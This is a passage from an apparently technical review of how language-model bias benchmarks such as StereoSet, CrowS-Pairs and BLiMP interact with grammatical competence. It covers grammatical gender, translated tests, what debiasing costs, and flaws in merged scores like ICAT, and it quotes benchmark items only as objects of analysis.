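Conversely, a bias score can depend on grammar. StereoSet includes the item "My mother is the most caring/hate person i know", where "caring" is the stereotyped choice and "hate" the counter-stereotyped one. "The most hate person" is ungrammatical, so a model may prefer "caring" without associating it with mothers.

Suppose a test has 100 items, and in ten of them the counter-stereotyped sentence contains a grammatical error. A model with good grammar and no bias prefers the stereotyped sentence in all ten, and in half of the other 90. Its stereotype score is 55, which looks like bias. If debiasing damages its grammar so badly that it guesses on the ten faulty items, its score falls to 50, and the damage would count as a reduction in bias.

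*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) lists 22 common pitfalls in bias tests of this kind, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Some pitfalls concern what the tests treat as a stereotype, and others concern how the items control wording and turn an idea into a measurement. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) used this list to revise the gender items of both tests. An expert reviewed each item without knowing which test it came from, then corrected or removed it, which reduced the 462 original items to 410. Two other annotators checked samples of the original and edited items and agreed substantially with the expert (average Cohen's kappa of 0.694).

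Many faults were not grammatical. The item "Her mother was very nurturing/masculine" changes the adjective instead of the person, so it partly measures which adjective is more common. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar split it into two pairs that change only the person: "Her mother/father was very nurturing" and "Her father/mother was very masculine". They removed "The young/old grandfather spoiled his grandchildren to no end" because it is about age.

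They then scored about 20 versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, some of them debiased, on both tests. If the tests measure the same thing, they should rank the models similarly. The table shows the rank correlation between the tests, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, for the original pseudo-log-likelihood and for Kauf and Ivanova's corrected version.

| Items | Original scoring | Corrected scoring |
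|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.325 | 0.289 |
| Edited | 0.447 | 0.346 |
| Edited and balanced by type of stereotype | 0.667 | 0.571 |

With so few models, the gain from editing alone could easily be due to chance. Balancing the types of stereotype made a larger difference. Items about roles and behavior make up 53.5% of the *CrowS-Pairs* set but 22.0% of the StereoSet one, so Zakizadeh and Pilehvar weighted the items to give each type equal influence. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from the choice of stereotypes than from faulty wording.

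The choice of bias test can change the verdict on a debiasing method. Counterfactual data augmentation lowered the smaller BERT model's stereotype score from 56.0 to 49.5 on *CrowS-Pairs*, but only from 62.2 to 61.5 on StereoSet. A researcher who used only *CrowS-Pairs* would conclude that the bias was gone, even though the StereoSet score barely changed.

### Languages in which every noun has a gender

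In Spanish or French, the same word endings carry grammatical and social information. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, writes that "gender" was originally a linguistic term for classes of nouns, and that in the mid-1970s feminist scholars began using it for social relations between the sexes. The Spanish word "mesa" (table) is feminine only in the grammatical sense, while "enfermera" (female nurse) is feminine in both.

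A bias measure designed for English can mistake grammar for bias in a language with grammatical gender. In English, a researcher can call a model's representation of "nurse" biased if it is closer to words for women than to words for men. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* that the Spanish "enfermera" should be closer to words for women, because it means a female nurse. They instead look for an asymmetry between masculine and feminine forms. For example, the vector for the English "lawyer" was closer to "abogado", a male lawyer, than to "abogada", a female one.

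To separate social gender from grammatical gender, they found one direction in the word vectors that distinguishes words such as "man" and "woman", and another that distinguishes about 3,000 masculine nouns from 3,000 feminine ones. The cosine of the angle between the directions was 0.389, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical, so about 15% of the social direction's squared length lay along the grammatical one. They subtracted that part from the social direction and adjusted the word vectors along what remained. In Spanish, this cut their measure of bias from 3.69 to 0.31, while the vectors' score on a word-similarity test barely changed, from 0.739 to 0.736.

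Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, extend the idea to models whose word vectors depend on the sentence. They also criticize recent multilingual tests, including EuroGEST, which covers 30 European languages, for treating grammatical gender as social gender. In simple template sentences, removing the grammatical direction eliminated 96% to 99% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things and preserved 76% to 92% of the gap between male and female forms of occupations, so the separation is incomplete. Neither study shows how to divide a log-ratio between two phrases into a grammatical part and a social part.

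Likelihood comparisons are more difficult in Spanish than in English because more grammar pairs depend on a person's gender. English marks gender mainly on pronouns, but Spanish also marks it on adjectives, as in "María está cansada" (María is tired), where the masculine form would be "cansado". A model that associates María less strongly with women could lose points on any such pair.

However, Spanish offers a control that English lacks. The noun in "la mesa roja" (the red table) requires a feminine adjective, so "la mesa rojo" is ungrammatical, and nobody's gender is involved. If a debiased model still passes pairs about tables but fails pairs about María, it has kept the agreement rule and lost an association between a name and a gender. If it fails both, debiasing has damaged agreement itself. Zmigrod and colleagues used only phrases about people, so they could not make this distinction.

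### Repairing the pairs

The simplest fix for *BLiMP* is to report the four name-dependent paradigms separately. GPT-2 averages 81.1% over the other 63, close to its full score of 81.5%. If a debiased version lost only its associations between names and gender, its average over the 63 would stay the same while its full score would fall by about 1.5 points. But leaving out the four paradigms removes the test's main evidence about gender agreement, which debiasing is especially likely to affect.

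Replacing the names keeps that evidence. "My sister can't help herself" and "My sister can't help himself" test the same rule as the Katherine pair, but "sister" is female by definition. A lower score on these pairs after debiasing would mean the model had lost either some grammar or the meaning of "sister", and a debiasing method should preserve both.

A test that states a person's pronouns first, as *MISGENDERED* does, can measure agreement and the influence of the name together. The table uses invented log-ratios of the likelihood of the correct word to that of the incorrect one in "Mary hugged herself" and "Mary hugged himself", after a sentence that gives Mary's pronouns.

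| Stated pronouns | Correct word | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| she/her | herself | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| he/him | himself | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Mean: how strongly the model follows the statement | | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Half the difference: influence of the name | | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Here debiasing has reduced the influence of the name by three quarters and left agreement intact. An ordinary pair without the first sentence would probably show only a drop. Half the difference also includes any general preference for "herself" over "himself", but averaging over equal numbers of men's and women's names cancels this out. The method requires a model that can use the stated pronouns, which many models in 2023 could not do reliably.

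Adding forms that speakers accept is harder to do fairly. Suppose that after "Mary hugged", a model gives "herself" a probability of 0.30, "himself" 0.35 and "themself" 0.10. The model fails the original pair, but if "themself" also counts as correct, the accepted forms total 0.40 and the model passes. But any added form raises the total on its side, so some of the improvement is automatic. A better contrast uses a word that is wrong whatever Mary's gender, such as "myself". The pair "Mary hugged herself" and "Mary hugged myself" tests agreement in person, and it doesn't penalize a model for preferring "themself" or "himself" after "Mary".

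Jumelet and colleagues counted how often subjects and verbs match, separately for each combination of verb type, word order and grammatical feature, so a language could have strict agreement for singular subjects but not for plural ones. A researcher can adapt this count to dialects, but would need a sizable collection of text in each one, with the subjects and verbs labeled. On transcripts of East Anglian speech, the count would probably exclude "He don't like it" from the list of errors but keep many other errors.

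## What happens to each score when the other changes?

A stereotype score of 50 is ideal, but a model that cannot tell the two versions of an item apart will also score about 50, because it will prefer the stereotyped version about half of the time. A model with poor language ability can therefore look fair, so a change that damages a model can be mistaken for successful debiasing.

A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model understands a share k of the items, prefers the stereotype on 70% of those, and guesses on the rest:

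stereotype score = 70k + 50(1 − k)

If the model's preferences on the items it understands stay the same, its bias score is 70 when it understands every item, 60 when it understands half of them and 50 when it understands none.

Models that score higher on competence also tend to score higher on bias. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested nine models trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters and 16 standard models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Their competence score averaged *BLiMP*, a *BLiMP* supplement covering questions and dialogue, and EWoK, which tests basic knowledge about the world. Their bias score averaged *CrowS-Pairs* and StereoSet. The correlation between the two scores was 0.83 for the small-data models and 0.75 for the standard ones. With so few models, the true correlations could be anywhere from about 0.4 to over 0.9.

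The correlation has at least two possible causes. Models that learn more from their training text may pick up more of its stereotypes along with its grammar, or weak models may guess more often. Trhlik and colleagues note that some of the small-data models have learned too few words to display biases, which suggests that those models are guessing.

### Lower bias scores outside English

Auditors often translate an English bias test and take a lower score in another language as a sign of less bias. Kumar (2026) examined this practice in *Lost in Translation* with ten open models of 7 to 11 billion parameters. The test had 362 English items, mostly from StereoSet and the question-answering bias test BBQ, which Google Translate converted into seven other languages. Each item has a context and three continuations, one stereotyped, one counter-stereotyped and one unrelated.

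Kumar's score for an item uses the average log-probability per token of the stereotyped continuation, ℓ(s), and of the counter-stereotyped one, ℓ(c):

score = e^ℓ(s) / (e^ℓ(s) + e^ℓ(c))

The score is 0.5 if the model has no preference. Averages of −2.0 and −2.2 would give 0.55. The table shows the means over the ten models.

| Language | Mean score | Items where the stereotype wins | Fall from English | Models with a reliable fall | Sense measure |
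|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.536 | 63% | | | 0.68 |
| Spanish | 0.528 | 57% | 0.007 | 0 of 10 | 0.60 |
| French | 0.519 | 57% | 0.017 | 1 of 10 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 54% | 0.019 | 3 of 10 | 0.63 |
| Arabic | 0.516 | 56% | 0.020 | 5 of 10 | 0.59 |
| Korean | 0.510 | 54% | 0.026 | 5 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 51% | 0.029 | 6 of 10 | 0.57 |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 54% | 0.030 | 8 of 10 | 0.56 |

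The last column, which Kumar calls fluency, measures how well a model distinguishes the two plausible continuations from the unrelated one. It tests sense rather than grammar. In an item about a nurse finishing a night shift, for example, the unrelated continuation is a grammatical sentence about the coffee in the hospital cafeteria.

The stereotype score fell below its English level in all 70 combinations of model and language. The sense measure also fell in every language, from 0.68 in English to 0.56 in Hindi. The languages with the lowest sense values had the largest falls in stereotype score, which is the pattern guessing would produce.

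Some of the fall could come from the change of wording, since rephrasing an item in the same language also moves bias scores. Kumar measured this effect by translating the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and by having Claude rewrite 100 of them. These rewordings typically moved a model's average by 0.008. Kumar then ran a permutation test, randomly flipping the signs of the items' changes 20,000 times to see how often chance produces an average change as large as the real one. The test confirmed 28 of the 70 falls and none of the 30 changes from machine rewording. It would miss many small shifts, because it detected an artificial shift of 0.02 only 19% of the time.

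The ten models were tested on the same translations, so their results are not independent. Kumar therefore also averaged the models' results for each item and subtracted the effect of rewording. Scores in Hindi, Swahili and Korean still fell by 0.025 to 0.029. Scores in French, Chinese and Arabic fell by 0.016 to 0.018, which was barely significant, and the fall in Spanish was too small to distinguish from zero.

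Kumar concludes that the lower averages are not evidence of less bias. If the models had become neutral, individual item scores would have moved closer to 0.5. Their average distance from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and 0.11 to 0.16 in six of the other languages. The distance was smaller in Hindi, at 0.08, but only because its longer continuations dilute the effect of a single word. With summed log-probabilities, Hindi scores were as far from neutral as English ones.

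The models' preferences had instead shifted to different items. A model's score on an English item correlated at 0.48 with its score on the reworded item but only at 0.23 with its score on the translated one. When a model clearly favored the stereotype in English, translation reversed the preference in 23% of cases and brought it near neutral in 32%, compared with 15% and 16% for rewording. Opposite preferences cancel out, so the average approaches 0.5 even if each one is strong.

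These preferences were not random, at least in Hindi and Spanish. When another model reworded the translated items within each language, the old and new scores correlated at 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish, though these figures are optimistic because the rewordings stayed close to the originals. Kumar also found that the fall was statistically unchanged among items on which the models clearly preferred the plausible continuations to the unrelated one, so guessing is a poor explanation for most of the fall, despite the match between the two columns of the table. We cannot tell from Kumar's data whether the models hold different associations in each language or whether translation changed what the items express.

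Translation can also make a model look falsely neutral. In 37 translated items, the two continuations became identical, usually because the language does not mark gender on the pronoun, as in Swahili, or drops the pronoun, as in Spanish. Two identical strings always score 0.5, so an auditor who kept these items would count each one as perfectly fair. Kumar removed them.

### What debiasing costs a small model

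Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, measured grammar and bias before and after debiasing the smallest version of GPT-2. They first looked for the attention heads that contribute most to gender bias. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 makes "she" more probable than "he". To test a head, they replaced its output for this phrase with its output for "The man said that" and measured how much the prediction changed. They also used an automated search for the whole circuit of components that produce the bias, and their own method, DiffMask+, which learns which heads to replace. The three methods agreed on five of the top ten heads.

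They then continued training only the chosen parts on natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. For comparison, they trained the full model, larger groups of layers, and ten random heads that no method had selected. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

Besides accuracy on *BLiMP*, they reported perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 24 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 24 tokens, so lower is better. GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 23.69 on Wikipedia articles.

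Each of the three bias measures is the share of items on which the model prefers the stereotyped version. One uses the gender items of *CrowS-Pairs*. Another uses WinoBias, whose sentences mention two occupations and a pronoun that refers to one of them. The third uses the sentences about professions that the team had used to find the heads. The table shows each change as a percentage of the original model's score, and a positive number is always an improvement.

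| Part trained further | BLiMP | Subject–verb agreement | Gender agreement | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | −3.9 | −2.9 | +1.2 | −44.2 | −1.4 | +4.6 | +2.3 |
| All attention layers | −2.0 | −1.4 | +1.4 | −19.1 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Last four attention layers | −3.4 | +0.4 | −1.2 | −12.6 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.2 |
| Ten random heads | −3.0 | −0.9 | +0.2 | −17.0 | −0.2 | +1.9 | +1.3 |
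| Ten heads found by replacement | −3.0 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −16.6 | +3.5 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| Ten heads found by DiffMask+ | −2.4 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −17.5 | +4.8 | +0.9 | +2.9 |

Every variant lost accuracy on *BLiMP*. The original model scored 80%, and the relative losses ranged from 2.0% to 4.6%, or about 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The largest loss came from training the whole circuit, a variant the table omits.

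Chintam and colleagues conclude that training small sets of heads did not hurt agreement, and the last two rows support this. Subject–verb agreement did fall when they trained the full model, all the attention layers or the whole circuit. Accuracy on gender agreement, the paradigm with the Katherine pairs, stayed between 94% and 97%, so this kind of debiasing left the association between names and gender largely intact.

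The *BLiMP* loss must therefore come mainly from other kinds of grammar. The two agreement tests cover seven of the 67 paradigms, and for the DiffMask+ heads, the other 60 lost about 2.2 points on average. The team doesn't identify the paradigms that lost most, so we can't tell which rules were most affected. The agreement scores alone would not have shown the loss, and readers who saw only the overall score might have suspected that agreement had caused it.

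A different variant did best on each bias measure. The DiffMask+ heads gave the best result on *CrowS-Pairs*, the full model on WinoBias and the last four attention layers on the professions sentences. Training the full model slightly worsened the *CrowS-Pairs* score. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the tests measure different forms of gender bias, which the model may represent in different components.

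The random heads are the most informative comparison. Training them lowered *BLiMP* accuracy and raised perplexity as much as training the heads found by replacement, but it did not reliably reduce bias on any measure. Most of the damage seems to come from further training on a narrow set of sentences, whether or not that training removes bias. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the sizes of these changes may differ in newer models.

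### A recent study with minimal pairs

Trhlik and colleagues compared debiasing methods on BERT and on two models trained on about 100 million words. They measured competence with the same average of *BLiMP*, its supplement and EWoK. They also debiased the training text before training one of the small models from scratch. Counterfactual data augmentation, which adds gender-swapped copies, made the text about 59% longer. The model trained on this text at first learned more slowly than one trained on the original, but it nearly caught up with longer training, and its measured bias stayed clearly lower.

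The team then added an equal number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences instead of the swapped ones. Competence fell by the same amount, but bias fell only a little. As in Chintam and colleagues' test with random heads, a change not meant to reduce bias lowered competence about as much as the debiasing change did.

Removing toxic sentences produced the same pattern, lowering bias significantly and competence slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered competence equally but did not lower bias as much. Repeating the augmentation experiment with four random seeds gave similar results.

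Competence doesn't always fall when bias does. Trhlik and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite the training text, randomly changing references to gender and race. This reduced bias more than swapping words did, and competence rose slightly, possibly because the rewriting repaired some badly written sentences. Training a finished model with a loss designed to reduce bias produced the largest falls in both bias and competence.

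These results are better evidence about grammar than most recent work on debiasing, but the average they track can stay almost the same when grammar changes. For example, a model could lose two points on *BLiMP* and gain two on EWoK. The models are also small, and Trhlik and colleagues recommend using them to explore methods that researchers should then confirm on larger ones.

### Larger models and the language modeling score

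Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, debiased models of up to 8 billion parameters by editing a small share of their weights. They used two objectives to train small networks that calculate the edits. The first makes a stereotyped sentence and its counterpart equally probable. The second, the retention loss, penalizes changes to the probability of a meaningless version such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys".

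The competence measure was StereoSet's language modeling score, the percentage of comparisons in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the meaningful completion than to the meaningless one. Guessing gives a score of 50. The table shows the results for gender, including those for two models that were also edited without the retention loss.

| Model | Stereotype score, before | Stereotype score, after | Language modeling score, before | Language modeling score, after |
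|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 | 49.4 | 93.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-2 medium, no retention loss | 65.6 | 52.6 | 93.4 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 | 48.6 | 94.6 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2B, no retention loss | 69.3 | 50.8 | 94.6 | 65.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 | 46.2 | 93.6 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 | 49.2 | 95.8 | 82.4 |

Without the retention loss, GPT-2 medium looked fair because its stereotype score was close to the ideal, but it preferred the meaningless completion in most comparisons, which is worse than guessing. Gemma without the retention loss had an even better stereotype score, 50.8, but its language modeling score was not far above chance.

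With the retention loss, the share of comparisons in which Llama 3 preferred the meaningless completion rose from 4.2% to 17.6%. This is a substantial increase, although Xu and colleagues describe the damage with the retention loss as small. Llama 3 also lost 4.8, 1.9 and 0.1 points on the three question-answering benchmarks they ran.

The guessing calculation gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement in bias could come from this loss. If Llama 3 always prefers the meaningful completion on items it understands and guesses on the others, its language modeling scores imply that it understood 92% of the items before editing and 65% afterwards. That change alone would lower its stereotype score from 72.3 to about 65.7. The score actually fell to 49.2, so guessing would explain less than a third of the fall.

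The language modeling score also favors this method, because the retention loss protects the probabilities of meaningless completions and the score compares those with the probabilities of meaningful ones. Xu and colleagues trained and tested on different words, but the type of comparison was the same. Grammar pairs would have been a more independent check, because nothing in the training protected grammatical agreement.

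Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested BiasEdit and three other methods on ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, using the StereoSet items in which each completion is a whole new sentence. Averaged over methods, the language modeling score fell in seven of the ten models, and one of these, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, also became more biased. The score generally fell more in smaller models. This differs from the results of Xu and colleagues, where the largest model, Llama 3, lost the most on the gender items.

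BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score in 72.5% of Chand and colleagues' runs, the best rate of the four methods, but its results also varied the most. They count any fall in the stereotype score as a success, even if the score was already below 50 and moved further from it. For the language modeling score, they count an item as correct if either of the two meaningful completions beats the unrelated one. A model that guessed at random would get about 67% of items correct under this rule, so their language modeling scores look higher than Xu and colleagues' would for a model of the same ability.

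### Would a general test suite notice a loss of agreement?

Many researchers check competence with a suite of language tasks instead. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) present HEIMAT, a method that prompts a model to reveal its associations and then trains it to make the same predictions whichever group a sentence mentions. They checked competence with GLUE, a suite of nine English tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The average score barely changed, going from 79.24 to 79.09 for BERT and from 52.31 to 52.00 for Llama 2.

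Only one of the nine tasks, CoLA, tests grammar directly, by asking whether a sentence is acceptable. After debiasing, the CoLA score of TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fell from 51.34 to 48.48, but the nine-task average stayed at about 76 because other scores rose. Random variation in the other tasks can also hide a drop in the CoLA score. In the same table, a different debiasing method lowered BERT's score on WNLI, a very small task, from 56.34 to 40.85. This lowered the average by 1.7 points, as much as a 15-point drop on CoLA would have.

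The test procedure may also repair a damaged model. Lan and colleagues trained every model except Llama 2 further on each task before testing it, so a model that had lost some grammar could relearn what CoLA requires. They tested Llama 2 without that training, and it scored only 18.64 on CoLA before debiasing, so it had little measured ability to lose.

The gap is wider in French. French articles and adjectives must agree with the noun, and Lan and colleagues adapted their prompts to this. But their competence check consisted of three tasks, on paraphrases, inference and product reviews. The average for CamemBERT, a French model, rose from 89.05 to 89.18. A model can do all three tasks well even if it has begun to prefer phrases such as "un chanteuse" (a female singer with a masculine article), because the error rarely changes what a sentence means. The naive swap did this kind of grammatical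 damage in Spanish in 2019.

Other recent studies used similar checks. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) tested models like BERT on GLUE and masked-word prediction, and models that read from left to right on perplexity and five benchmarks. *GRADIEND* (2025) compared methods on GPT-2 using the language modeling score, GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE. One variant lowered the stereotype score from 62.6 to 59.1, and the changes in all three competence scores were within their margins of error. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) tested Llama models on general language modeling and a set of reasoning questions. Parihar and colleagues tested some models on downstream tasks, but used only StereoSet for Llama 3.2.

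Perplexity covers every token in a text and is not specifically sensitive to agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in 20 must agree, and that the model gives the correct form a probability of 0.2 and the incorrect form 0.05. If damage makes both equally likely, at 0.125, the model no longer prefers the correct form. The negative log-probability of each such token rises by log(0.2/0.125), or 0.47, which adds about 0.0235 to the average over all tokens. Perplexity rises by only 2.4%, from 23.69 to about 24.25 for GPT-2 small. In Chintam and colleagues' experiments, perplexity rose by at least 12.6% while agreement mostly held.

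A task suite will probably detect damage that affects everything the model does, as when Llama 3 lost nearly five points on a benchmark after BiasEdit. It is unlikely to detect a loss limited to agreement, and larger changes in perplexity could easily hide one. Chintam et al. and Trhlik et al. used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical phrases, but only in English, where swapping gendered words seldom breaks agreement. Evidence is scarcer for languages such as Spanish and Hebrew, where debiasing is more likely to damage agreement.

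## How have grammar and bias been merged into one number?

When a study scores models on both competence and bias, there is often no clear winner, because one model is more competent and another is less biased. Some researchers therefore merge the two scores. The best-known merged score is the idealized context association test score (ICAT), from the StereoSet bias test. Its competence component measures whether a model can tell sense from nonsense, not grammar, so researchers who want a merged score to reflect grammar have to include a grammar score themselves.

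### Three completions per item

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2021) collected 16,995 items about 321 terms such as "mother", "software developer" and "Muslim". Each item has a context and a stereotyped, a counter-stereotyped and a meaningless completion. In half of the items, the completion is a word that fills a blank, as in "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys", where the choices are "soft", "determined" and "fish". In the other half, it is a sentence that follows the context. Paid workers in the United States wrote the items, and the team kept the 83% on which at least three of five validators agreed about the labels.

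The team also tried to collect neutral completions but gave up because workers could not write them reliably. One worker wrote "The chess player was bearded" as a neutral completion, although people commonly picture both chess players and bearded men as wise.

The meaningless completion helps identify models that look unbiased only because they model language poorly. The language modeling score (lms) from the previous section is how often a model prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one, and the stereotype score (ss) is how often it prefers the stereotype. Nadeem and colleagues compute both for each term and average over terms. They chose lms over perplexity because perplexities aren't comparable between models with different vocabularies.

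"Our housekeeper is a banana", one of the paper's examples of nonsense, is grammatical. Some meaningless completions do break a rule, such as "more fish than boys", which puts a noun where an adjective belongs, so lms may measure a little grammar by accident. Replacing lms with pair accuracy would make the product sensitive to agreement errors such as "El ingeniera bueno", but the adapted score would not keep all the properties of the original.

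### The formula and its axioms

ICAT multiplies lms by a term for how close ss is to 50:

ICAT = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

The second factor, here called closeness, is 1 when ss is 50 and falls to 0 when ss is 0 or 100. Nadeem and colleagues derived the formula from three axioms:

- An ideal model, with an lms of 100 and an ss of 50, scores 100.
- A fully biased model, with an ss of 0 or 100, scores 0 whatever its lms.
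- A model that chooses at random, with an lms and an ss of 50, scores 50.

The formula would still satisfy all three axioms if the closeness were squared or replaced by its square root. The table applies the original formula and these two variants to four of the paper's nine pretrained models. The last two columns are new calculations from the published lms and ss.

| Model | lms | ss | ICAT | With closeness squared | With its square root |
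|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 83.6 | 56.4 | **73.0** | 63.6 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 88.3 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 56.5 | **79.0** |
| XLNet large | 78.2 | 54.0 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 75.0 |
| RoBERTa base | 68.2 | 50.5 | 67.5 | **66.8** | 67.9 |

Bold marks the best of all nine models in each column. Each formula picks a different winner, so the ranking depends on how heavily bias counts, which the axioms don't specify. Nadeem and colleagues assume that language modeling and fairness matter equally, so in the product a 1% relative loss in lms cancels a 1% relative gain in closeness. But a one-point change in each score does not have the same effect. For a model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60, moving ss one point closer to 50 raises ICAT by 1.8, as much as adding 2.25 points to lms.

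ICAT also depends on every choice made in measuring its two components, lms and ss. Scoring XLNet large with pseudo-log-likelihoods lowered its lms from 78.2 to 61.3 and its ICAT from 72.0 to 56.5, while its ss stayed at 54.0.

### Credit for guessing

The next table shows four invented models. The last column replaces lms with 2 × accuracy − 1, where accuracy is lms as a share between 0 and 1, so that chance performance scores zero.

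| Invented model | lms | ss | ICAT | Chance-corrected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 72 | 0.64 |
| B | 72 | 50 | 72 | 0.44 |
| C (flips a coin) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 98 | 75 | 49 | 0.48 |

Models A and B tie on ICAT, although B ranks nonsense higher in 28% of comparisons and A in 10%. Among real models, XLNet large and GPT-2 medium nearly tie on ICAT, at 72.0 and 71.7, but their lms scores are 78.2 and 85.9.

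Model C performs at chance and still outranks D, which almost always rates sensible text as more likely than nonsense but favors the stereotype three times out of four. The third axiom causes this by giving a random model half the maximum score. Correcting for chance abandons that axiom, separates A from B, and ranks C last.

The same flaw can raise a damaged model's score. When Xu and colleagues edited Gemma 2B without the retention loss, as described in the previous section, its lms fell sharply while its ss moved almost to 50, and its ICAT rose from 58.1 to 64.3. The chance-corrected product fell from 0.55 to 0.30, which much better reflects a model that had lost most of its ability to tell sense from nonsense. ICAT does fall when the damage is more extreme. After the same treatment, GPT-2 medium's lms fell to 41.0 and its ICAT fell from 64.3 to 38.9.

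The same chance correction works for pair accuracy, because guessing on grammar pairs also gives 50%. It needs a different constant if the rule for counting successes changes, as it does in practice. Chand and colleagues repeat the axiom that a random model scores 50, but under their looser rule guessing gives an lms, and therefore an ICAT, of about 67. That is slightly higher than the 66.5 scored by a model with an lms of 95 and an ss of 65. Under this rule the correction would be 3 × accuracy − 2.

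A recent study shows why this matters. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested whether quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, makes models less fair. Their results table gives ss and ICAT but leaves out lms. Dividing ICAT by the closeness recovers it approximately:

| Model before quantization | ss | ICAT | Implied lms |
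|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 50.1 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 66.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.1 | 64.2 | 65.7 |

Al Hakim and colleagues define lms as the share of items on which the model picks one of the two related completions, so blind choice among the three gives 66.7. With 2,122 items, the standard error is about one point. All three models are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, which would also produce an ss near 50. The study probably scored the completions incorrectly, because these are capable models. Xu and colleagues measured an lms of 95.8 for the closely related Llama 3 8B on StereoSet's gender items, where chance is only 50. Al Hakim and colleagues nevertheless read small falls in ICAT, many of them under one point, as losses of fairness. Reporting lms in its own column would have made the problem obvious, whereas an ICAT of 66 looks respectable beside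 the published scores of GPT-2 and BERT.

### Other ways of merging

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, turn the product upside down so that a higher number means more bias:

bias score = 1 − LMS × SS

Here LMS is the share of items on which the model does not pick the meaningless completion, and SS is the closeness term, which is 1 for a balanced model. A model that picks at random has an LMS of 2/3 and an SS of 1, which gives a bias score of 0.33. A model that always picks a sensible completion but prefers the stereotype two times out of three also gets 0.33. The name "bias score" makes it harder to notice that picking meaningless completions raises the score, just as preferring stereotypes does.

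For BBQ, the question-answering test, the same study uses a different product. It multiplies the share of answers that wrongly name a group by (2 × the stereotyped share of those answers − 1). A model that guesses blindly names the two groups equally often, which makes the second factor zero. It therefore gets the ideal score of 0 on BBQ, but looks one-third biased on the other test.

Averages are another option. A power mean of N scores m₁ to m_N is

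M = ((m₁^p + m₂^p + … + m_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

A power mean with p = 1 is the ordinary average. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the basis of the F-scores used to rate grammar-correction software. The lower p is, the closer the result is to the lowest score. For scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.70, the harmonic mean is 0.64, and the power mean with p = −5 is 0.57.

For Jigsaw, a test of whether models can recognize toxic comments, Al Hakim and colleagues compute the AUC on subsets of comments chosen for each group. They merge the groups' results using a power mean with p = −5, so that a model cannot make up for failing one group by doing well on the others. The final score is a weighted sum, 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.75 × bias AUC. Anyone can read and change the weights, but a good score on one side can compensate for a very bad one on the other, which a product mostly prevents.

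Using a harmonic mean of competence and closeness would not fix how ICAT treats guessing. The four invented models would score 0.85, 0.84, 0.67 and 0.66, so the one that guesses at random would still score just above D. Correcting the competence score for chance matters more than choosing between a product and a mean.

### Why log-ratios need rescaling

Unlike a percentage, a log-ratio has no upper limit, so a researcher can't multiply it by a bias score without rescaling it first. If two equally biased models had mean grammar log-ratios of 3 and 6, the second would get twice the merged score, although the first already makes the correct phrase about 20 times as likely as the incorrect one. Dividing the grammar log-ratio by the bias log-ratio doesn't help, because the result grows without limit as the bias approaches zero. The "engineer" scores from 2019 are both log-ratios, so neither multiplying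 nor dividing would suit them.

The usual remedy is the function 1 / (1 + e^(−r)), which turns a log-ratio r into a number between 0 and 1. Log-ratios of 3 and 6 become 0.95 and 0.998. Kumar's stereotype score is equivalent to this function applied to the difference between average log-probabilities per token. Rescaling makes the choice between sums and averages matter much more. Take an invented bias pair of two ten-token sentences whose summed log-probabilities differ by 2. The sum gives a score of 0.88, which is far from neutral, and the average gives 0.55. With perfect competence, the merged scores would be 24 and 90.

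### What a balanced average can hide

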